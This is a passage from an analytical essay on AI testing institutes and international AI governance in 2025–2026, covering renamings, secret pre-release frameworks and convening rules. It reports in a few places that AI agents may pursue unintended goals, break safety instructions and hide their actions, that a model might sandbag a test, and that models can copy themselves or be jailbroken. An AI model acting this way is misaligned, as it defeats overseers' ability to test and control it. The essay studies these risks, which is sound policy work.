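The centre also lacked a permanent leader. Chris Fall, who became director after the dismissal in April, resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over as acting director, as Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. Raman was still doing both jobs in November.

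In September Trump ordered all federal departments to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, its third name in less than three years. The 2025 renaming had removed a word the new government disliked. Trump has made the new term a test of loyalty. Giella reports that he has called people who do not use it "the enemy", although some federal agencies still write "AI".

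In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier. Two former government officials told the Associated Press, in a story that ABC News carried, that by November the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

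Critics fear that the White House could change or play down the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think the centre might gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. Both could happen, because officials who work closely with the president's advisers are more likely to have their warnings heard but also have more reason to soften them.

The centre has defenders in both parties. Budd wrote to the White House on 26 June asking it to let the centre publish as much of its research as possible. He argued that its public reports on Chinese models had warned American businesses away from unsafe products, and that open results helped other researchers. On 25 June, the House science committee had voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, also a Republican, to establish the centre in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House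 Science* (2026) reports that the bill would name the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation and double its authorised budget. Obernolte thought this was still too little, but withdrew an amendment to raise the budget further because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

OpenAI, one of the companies the centre tests, also asked for it to be strengthened. By Posen's reasoning, support from industry and both parties should have protected the centre's independence, but in early November it was still not publishing its research. The centre had escaped the worst of the conflict between the parties, but this did not protect it from the White House. Much of the dispute was within the administration, where some officials thought the June order gave another group work that the centre was already doing.

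### The unpublished testing framework

The administration also did not publish the voluntary framework under which companies submit their models, though the White House finished it in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Under the June order's framework, the government would get access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release, though an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90.

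Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. In September it narrowed its request to the framework and documents showing what the government had told companies, who its "trusted partners" were and what legal authority it relied on. The Office of the National Cyber Director answered on 30 October that it would release nothing, despite an agreement with the nonprofit in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

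The government had to list the records it was withholding, so the public at least knows they exist. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) counts 30 documents totaling 60 pages. One is a seven-page text called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government cited exemptions for classified information, material protected by another law, and privileged discussions among officials. It has a stronger case for withholding details of secret tests than for withholding every line of a policy that companies are supposed to follow. A judge could still order it to release some of the documents.

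This secrecy makes McCallum's objection more serious. If the government had published its rules, an opposition politician or a journalist could notice when it let a company ignore them. Outsiders can't do that now, so the government can make an exception with almost no political consequences. The secrecy also keeps the public from knowing whether a bad test result from the centre's staff would delay a release.

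### What Republicans and Democrats think

American voters disagree about AI safety much less than their leaders' speeches suggest. In a Gallup poll of more than 3,000 adults in spring 2025, conducted for the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. Among Democrats the share was 88%, and among Republicans 79%. In a Pew Research Center survey that June, about half of each party's supporters said they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

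The parties differed more over whom to trust. Pew found that 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. This may be because Republicans had more confidence in a government led by their own president, in which case the gap would probably reverse under a Democratic president. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although many Republicans have since supported such a ban.

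These surveys predate the AI break-ins of summer 2026, so opinion may have changed. Polls also show what people say they prefer, which may differ from what they care about when they vote. But these surveys give little reason to think that AI testing has to divide the parties.

A prominent leader could still make AI safety divisive. In a survey experiment during the 2008 US presidential election, the political scientist Stephen Nicholson told some respondents that Barack Obama or John McCain supported a particular policy. The candidate's support did not win over voters in his own party, but it turned voters in the other party against the policy. In an experiment that Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope published in 2019, many Republicans did follow their leader, moving towards a liberal position when told that Donald Trump held it and towards a conservative one when told that he held that instead.

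Neither experiment was about AI, and people may be harder to sway on a danger they have seen in the news. But the results support keeping technical bodies low-profile. Few voters have an opinion about the director of a testing institute, so the director's support for a safety measure gives opponents of the president no new reason to dislike it. The president's support might bring in sceptical Republicans, if Barber and Pope are right, but it could also put off some Democrats who would otherwise have backed the measure.

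### Whether the quieter names helped

| Body | Purpose when founded | Purpose after renaming | Published work after renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | Test models for misuse, harm to society and loss of human control | Much the same serious risks, with more on crime and nothing on bias | Frequent reports, including on loss of control |
| American institute | Safety tests, research and guidance | Security risks, foreign models and help for industry | Detailed reports mainly on Chinese models, and very little since June 2026 |
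| The Network | Research, joint tests, interpretation of results and help for members with less capacity | Science of measurement and evaluation | Guidance on running tests, with little on interpreting them |

A hopeful observer could say that the new names let the testing continue, and the British case best supports this view. Two months after it dropped "safety" from its name, the British institute published RepliBench, a set of tests that measure whether an AI model could copy itself to other computers without permission. It later started a fund for research on keeping advanced AI under human control. Both subjects are among those that people worried about AI catastrophe most wanted governments to study. The institute gave up its work on bias, which mattered to other people, but kept most of its original purpose.

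It has not yet faced a hostile government, however, so its survival shows only that it can outlast a change of government when both main parties support it. British ministers could cut its funding or stop its reports if they changed their minds.

The American centre also did useful work in its first year under a new name. In 2025 its staff found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them. That September the centre published a study of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The most secure of them complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models in the study.

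That was a real safety finding, but it was also convenient for the administration, and Lutnick presented the study as proof of American superiority. In late 2024, before the renaming, the institute and its British counterpart published detailed reports on new American models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Since then, the institute's most prominent public evaluations have been of Chinese models. Its findings on Kimi K3, another Chinese model, came from the joint assessment with Britain in July 2026 and are a rare example of its work becoming public after the order to stop. The centre may well have warned American companies privately about serious problems, but the public cannot check.

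Carvao's reading therefore fits the American record better than MacKenzie's, at least since June 2026. The new name probably helped the centre survive for a year under a government that disliked the old one. But it gave the centre little protection once Mythos and similar models made AI testing a matter of national security, even though neither the name nor the party in power had changed. A low profile is most useful to a technical body while senior politicians have little interest in its work, and they become interested when the results matter most.

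In the terms of the delegation model, the White House has faced only minor consequences for overruling the American centre, so far a senator's letter, questions from Congress, a lawsuit and some critical news reports. Obernolte's bill would make it harder for a commerce secretary to remake the centre with a press statement. But putting an organisation into law does not by itself protect its director from dismissal or give its staff the right to publish, so Congress would have to add those protections separately.

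## Dividing the work between leaders and technical bodies

Governments can easily ignore a testing institute when no elected politician has promised to act on its findings, and leaders cannot respond to a dangerous model if nobody is responsible for telling them about it. Several designs try to connect leaders and technical bodies. They differ mainly in who may edit the experts' conclusions and who can call leaders to a meeting.

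### What testers cannot settle

In 1972 the physicist Alvin Weinberg coined the term "trans-science" for questions that sound scientific but that scientists cannot answer. Some would need impossibly large experiments. He reported that a laboratory would need about eight billion mice to find out directly whether a very small dose of radiation raises the mutation rate by half a percent. How likely an AI model is to cause a catastrophe is a similar question, because nobody can release the model a thousand times and count the catastrophes. Testers can measure what the model does in a simulated attack, but they have to estimate the risk of a real catastrophe.

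Even with a perfect estimate of a risk, someone must still decide how much of it to accept. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates industrial safety, treats a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of death as about the most a worker should face, and 1 in 10,000 as the most a plant should impose on the public. The tenfold difference is a value judgement, based on the view that workers gain more from the plant and have some choice about being there. The regulator first published limits of this kind in 1988, after a public inquiry into a planned nuclear power station concluded that judgements about tolerable risk should reflect public opinion.

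An invented example shows the same problem in AI. Suppose releasing a model would bring its users benefits worth $200 million a year but create a small yearly chance of a cyberattack that does $100 billion of damage. On average, the release is worthwhile if that chance is below 1 in 500. The testers can say only that it lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, so the expected damage is from $10 million to $1 billion a year. Someone has to decide how cautious to be within that range, and whether it is fair for American companies and their customers to get most of the benefit if hospital patients in Kenya might suffer the damage.

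### Who answers for the decision

Critics of depoliticization fear that experts will make such choices without admitting it. In a 1985 book about nuclear weapons, the political theorist Robert Dahl set out the democratic objection to rule by experts, which he called "guardianship" after the guardians in Plato's *Republic*. A strategist may know more than a voter about missiles, but has no special knowledge of how many deaths a country should risk to deter an enemy. Dahl thought Americans had left that judgement to specialists without ever deciding to do so. The political scientist Colin Hay argued in 2007 that politicians who keep handing decisions to experts give voters good reason to lose interest in politics.

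Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, makes the related complaint that the UN's panel of AI scientists uses a definition of AI that avoids mentioning the people who develop and train the systems. The panel adapted the definition from earlier ones by the OECD and the EU. He argues that the panel made a political choice in trying to be neutral, and that governments that rely on its work may copy it. He acknowledges that the panel also blamed most harm on decisions about design and deployment, so the definition may matter less than he fears.

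The danger is greater when testers choose what to measure. An institute that tests whether a model can help build a biological weapon, but not whether it can help defraud pensioners, has judged whose losses come first. When the British institute stopped working on bias, a minister announced the change, so people who disliked it knew whom to blame. If a testing team had quietly dropped the subject, hardly anyone outside would have noticed.

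Defenders of delegation reply that politicians can choose the goal and leave the rest to officials. British ministers do this when they set the Bank of England's inflation target, currently 2%. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the Bank's governor must write the finance minister an open letter explaining why and what the Bank will do. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor, argued in *Unelected Power* (2018) that legislators should delegate only when they can state a clear goal and check whether officials meet it. He also argued that legislators should keep large choices about values, or about who gains and who loses. By his standard, an AI institute could measure how much a model helps someone plan an attack, but legislators should decide how much help is too much.

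This is the better argument, though the work does not divide as neatly in AI as in monetary policy. No government has published an AI equivalent of the 2% inflation target. The choice of method also affects the result more than it does when measuring inflation, as the three institutes showed when they got different reading scores for the same model. Politicians would therefore have to approve both the test and the threshold before anyone knew which company's model would fail.

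### The Oxford Martin proposals

Velasco and colleagues set out the most detailed plan for joining the two levels in their 2025 memo on the AI summits. They proposed splitting each summit into two tracks, with Track 1 covering the governance of advanced AI and Track 2 covering uses of AI in the public interest. The host could choose the themes of Track 2 and invite a wide range of countries to it without removing safety from the agenda.

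Countries would qualify for Track 1 through their AI capabilities, legal authority over leading developers, experts or regulation. The memo's provisional list has fifteen countries, including the United States and China, plus the EU. Leading AI companies would also take part, perhaps as observers. A group of this size could reach agreement more easily than the hundred or so countries that came to Paris. But the list includes no country in Africa or Latin America, and Kenya is the only Network member missing from it. Dahl's objection applies here on an international scale, because people in the excluded countries would share the risks without a say in how much risk was acceptable.

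The past, present and next hosts would plan together, following a multi-year roadmap, so that the agenda didn't change with every host. A committee of Track 1 countries would set the agenda on advanced AI. Each host would still have the final say over what its own summit produced, so an unenthusiastic host could weaken the plan.

The memo compares three kinds of secretariat, the office that prepares meetings and keeps records. The host could do nearly everything itself, as in the G7. A small core team could stay from one summit to the next and work with staff appointed by the host. Or governments could create a permanent, independent office. Velasco and colleagues preferred the core team, which would remember earlier promises without needing a treaty or a large budget. A permanent office could track promises more thoroughly, but governments would have to negotiate its funding and location.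 Placing it in the OECD, for example, might put off China, which is not a member.

Ministers and technical experts would meet between the annual summits to check progress on earlier promises, discuss new scientific findings and prepare the leaders' decisions. After the Paris summit, Henry de Zoete, who co-wrote the memo and had advised Rishi Sunak on AI, said "We can't wait 12 months," according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Spring Newsletter*. Companies were by then releasing new models every quarter, and he called for a summit every six months. Governments have instead left sixteen months between the New Delhi and Geneva summits.

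Velasco suggested in her earlier essay that the summits could also coordinate the institutes through a common research agenda, data sharing and, in time, a joint framework for responding quickly to new AI risks. The framework comes closest to a rule for emergencies, but she mentioned it only as a possibility.

Governments have adopted little of this. In their July 2026 update, Velasco and colleagues noted that countries had volunteered to host the summits through 2028, which gives organisers roughly the two years' notice proposed in the memo. But the summits still had informal rules and a temporary secretariat, and the update again argued for the memo's main proposals. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since a core team would cost far less than a summit. According to the original memo, the hard part would be finding governments willing to give up some control, and too many rules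 could drive away the leaders whose interest had made the first summits work.

### How governments approve climate science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, gives governments a formal role in approving scientific findings. Volunteer scientists assess the published research and write a report that can run to thousands of pages. They also draft a much shorter Summary for Policymakers. Delegates from the member governments then meet the lead authors, usually for about a week, and review the summary line by line. The delegates must reach consensus, so one government can hold up a sentence. The authors can refuse any change that contradicts the full report.

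By contrast, governments "accept" the full report as a whole, which means they regard it as a balanced account of the science but have not negotiated its wording. The scientists therefore keep control of the evidence, while governments share responsibility for the summary that most ministers will read. Governments will find it awkward to dismiss a sentence as foreign propaganda after approving it.

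Politicians have also used the approval meetings to remove inconvenient findings. In Berlin in 2014, delegates cut about three quarters of the summary's text on international cooperation, according to Robert Stavins, one of the scientists responsible for that subject. They also removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, which some governments feared others would use against them in climate negotiations. The material remained in the full report, but few politicians would have looked there.

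Approving the science does not commit a government to doing anything about it. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of a report on the effects of 1.5°C of global warming. Two months later, at a climate conference in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report.

The IPCC's process would be too slow for AI, because its full assessments usually take five to seven years. The International AI Safety Report appears more often, partly because governments do not have to approve its wording. As a compromise, governments could approve a short list of findings once a year, while scientists could issue urgent warnings without permission. This would give leaders some responsibility for the evidence without letting any of them delay a warning.

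### The UN's panel and its Global Dialogue

The UN has separated science from politics more sharply than the IPCC has. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a separate Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They must declare conflicts of interest. They publish one report a year, which must be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", and can add shorter briefs on particular subjects.

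Governments and other participants then discuss AI at the Dialogue, which lasts up to two days a year. Its co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary that the participants do not have to approve. Neither body may deal with military AI. That restriction could cause problems in an incident like the imagined attack on Chinese banks, because governments would not know at first whether a foreign military was responsible.

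No government asked for a vote on the resolution. But after the secretary-general proposed the panel's members, an American representative complained that the selection had not been transparent. According to the Philippine newspaper the Inquirer, she added that the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. The secretary-general said an independent review had narrowed the field from more than 2,600 candidates.

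The panel's first report, published on 1 July 2026, mainly warned that safeguards could not keep up with AI's growing capabilities, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. The report also showed that few governments have much direct control over the technology. The United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China had 15%, Tanner and colleagues report.

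On 21 September, the day leaders published the Call for Control, the panel released its first brief, on the Hugging Face break-in. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), control can fail when an AI system has a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it and an environment that lets it do so. All three were present in a real system that summer. The immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The panel was more worried that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but said the uncertainty did not prove that people would stay in control.

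The panel could publish so soon after the incident because nobody at the UN has to review or approve its findings. The drawback is that no government has agreed to them either. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says that governments want assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. He thinks institutions lose their authority when they no longer balance these two needs.

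The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. It drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The summary's recurring themes were unequal access to AI, the capacity to use it, human rights, the protection of children, and cooperation. The Dialogue made no decision about frontier models and had no mandate to make one. In the private discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, several people saw the Dialogue as the first real chance for poorer countries to influence global AI governance, while others found it abstract.

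The second Dialogue has a slightly harder task, because its co-chairs must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests that the co-chairs use the panel's work to guide those talks. But the Dialogue has a mandate for only this one further meeting. At a review during its session that opens in September 2027, the UN General Assembly may decide whether to continue both bodies. The panel's scientists have three-year terms that run beyond that date, so they could still be writing reports for the Dialogue after it has ended.

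### From a mandate to a decision

None of these designs covers the whole path from a leader's request to a leader's decision. Suppose a dozen governments, including those of the United States and China, agreed to create one that did. Their leaders might name one danger, such as a model that lets a few people without expert training shut down part of a national power grid. They would ask their institutes to develop a test for this danger within six months, and fund the work for three years. Leaders have given such instructions before, as when the G20 asked the Financial Stability Board to monitor risks in the financial system.

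The plan could already fail at this point if leaders asked only for "appropriate" tests, because the institutes would have to guess how much danger was acceptable. It could also fail if leaders chose a threshold so high that no model would reach it while they were in office.

Suppose, though, that they set the threshold at success in 25% of simulated attacks. Testers in two countries then examine a new model, and it succeeds in 14 of 40 attempts, or 35%. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be between 22% and 50%. The model has crossed the threshold if the best estimate counts, but not if testers need to be 95% sure. If the testers ran 160 attempts and got the same rate, the range would narrow to between 28% and 43%, and the model would have crossed the threshold under either rule. The extra attempts would take time, though, and the company wants to release the model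 next week.

Testing can fail for reasons unrelated to statistics. The company might withhold the model, perhaps because its own government asked it to, as happened to the British institute in September 2026. The model might recognise the test and deliberately perform badly, or a government might forbid its institute to share the result. Having testers in two countries reduces the last risk. More independent testers outside government would also reduce it, and participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise generally favoured having more of them.

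Someone then has to declare that the model has crossed the threshold. The company will probably dispute the test, and its home government has an economic reason to agree with the company. Governments could name a small group of scientists in advance and give them 72 hours to confirm or reject the finding. But if each government picked an expert loyal to it, the scientists would just disagree along the same lines as their governments.

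If they confirm it, officials call the leaders together. Some leaders may refuse to come or send a deputy who cannot decide anything. News of the meeting might leak, and a rival company could hurry to release its own model before any restriction took effect. The leaders who attend could block the release, limit it to customers the company has checked, or accept the risk. Each government would then need the legal power to enforce the decision, and the testers would have to check whether the company complied.

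The most likely failure is that the leaders meet and cannot agree, so they could decide beforehand what happens if they do nothing. The United States used such a rule for military base closures, which almost everyone in Congress supported in general but opposed in their own districts. From 1991, an independent commission reviewed a list of bases to close. Congress could reject the whole list but could not remove individual bases, and if it did nothing, the closures went ahead. All four lists between 1991 and 2005 took effect. An equivalent rule for AI might hold back a model for 30 days unless the leaders voted to release it. Companies would object strongly, and governments would have to trust the testers much more than they do now.

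If each of the five steps (mandate, test, declaration, meeting and decision) had an independent 80% chance of working, the whole process would work only about a third of the time. In practice the steps would probably succeed or fail together, because leaders who care about the subject also fund the tests and attend the meeting. Relying on the process as the only protection against a dangerous model would still be unwise.

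### Who can call leaders together

Article 4 of NATO's founding treaty is one existing rule for convening governments. It requires the allies to consult whenever any of them believes a member's security is under threat. Poland requested consultations after Russian drones entered its airspace in September 2025, and the allies' ambassadors met the same day. No other member could veto the meeting, and national leaders did not have to travel.

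Experts have a larger role in the World Health Organization. Its director-general can declare an international emergency after consulting a committee of outside specialists. On 22 and 23 January 2020, the committee could not agree on whether the new coronavirus was an emergency. By 30 January, when it met again and advised a declaration, confirmed cases had risen from under 600 to almost 8,000. Many governments still did little for weeks, and an independent review later called February 2020 a "lost month". The declaration was late, but the larger failure was that it obliged governments to do little.

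The Call for Control proposes an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", in the text published by the President of Finland. It does not say which capabilities it means, who would measure them or who would declare that a model had crossed a threshold. It also leaves open whether presidents, ministers or ambassadors would attend, and what the meeting could decide. It asks UN members to build on existing mechanisms, but governments may disagree about which ones. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and which will probably be based in Shanghai. The American government would probably not attend an emergency meeting there.

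In the Paris Call, as published on Government.nl, governments, researchers and companies promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, singling out cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They also saw value in classifying incidents the same way and sharing early signs of serious harm, but they set no date for a common classification and did not say who would write it. Such a classification would let governments agree to meet whenever an incident reached a certain level.

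The Paris signatories did not ask the Network to set a threshold, decide whether a model had crossed one or warn leaders. It's also unclear how they could give the Network such a job, because only four of its ten members (Britain, Canada, France and Japan) are among the nine countries on the Dutch list of signatories.

A workable rule would probably have two stages. Any participating government, or the scientists who confirm test results, could call a meeting of ambassadors or ministers within a day or two. Heads of government would join only if the ambassadors or ministers could not agree, or if one government suspected another of an attack. Leaders would then be less likely to tire of false alarms, and no single government could prevent the first meeting. Some governments might call a meeting just to embarrass a rival, but an unnecessary meeting of ambassadors does little harm.

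### Meetings planned for 2027

Governments will have several chances to agree on such rules in 2027. The UN panel's next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May. The Geneva summit follows in June, and Britain will chair the G20 that year.

Switzerland is the kind of neutral host that Velasco and colleagues recommended, because the United States and China may both be willing to attend. However, it could not have bid under their rules, which let only Track 1 countries host, because it is not on their provisional list. Outside groups are already offering the Swiss organisers advice. Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* announced regular calls from spring 2026 to prepare recommendations that would go further than general principles. In *From Bletchley to Geneva*, the organisers of the Point Zero Forum, a Swiss finance conference, hope that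 Geneva will be where declarations "finally become durable governance frameworks". They are outsiders to the summit, which still has no permanent secretariat to maintain such a framework after the leaders leave.

Britain's plans for the G20 are brief but more closely linked to technical work. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham said on the call with Macron in November that Britain would try to advance international AI standards during its presidency, and offered the AI Security Institute's expertise. Britain also coordinates the Network, so it will be able to draft a request from leaders and help organise the technical response.

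The G20 has some advantages over the other meetings. Its members include the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa, and they expect their leaders to attend. But it works by consensus, so Trump or Xi could block any text, and Trump opposes robust regulation. The British hosts might do better to ask for something small, such as a common scale for the severity of AI incidents, with a named body to write it and a deadline. American and Chinese officials need such a scale for their own incident channel, and it would not stop any company from releasing a model.
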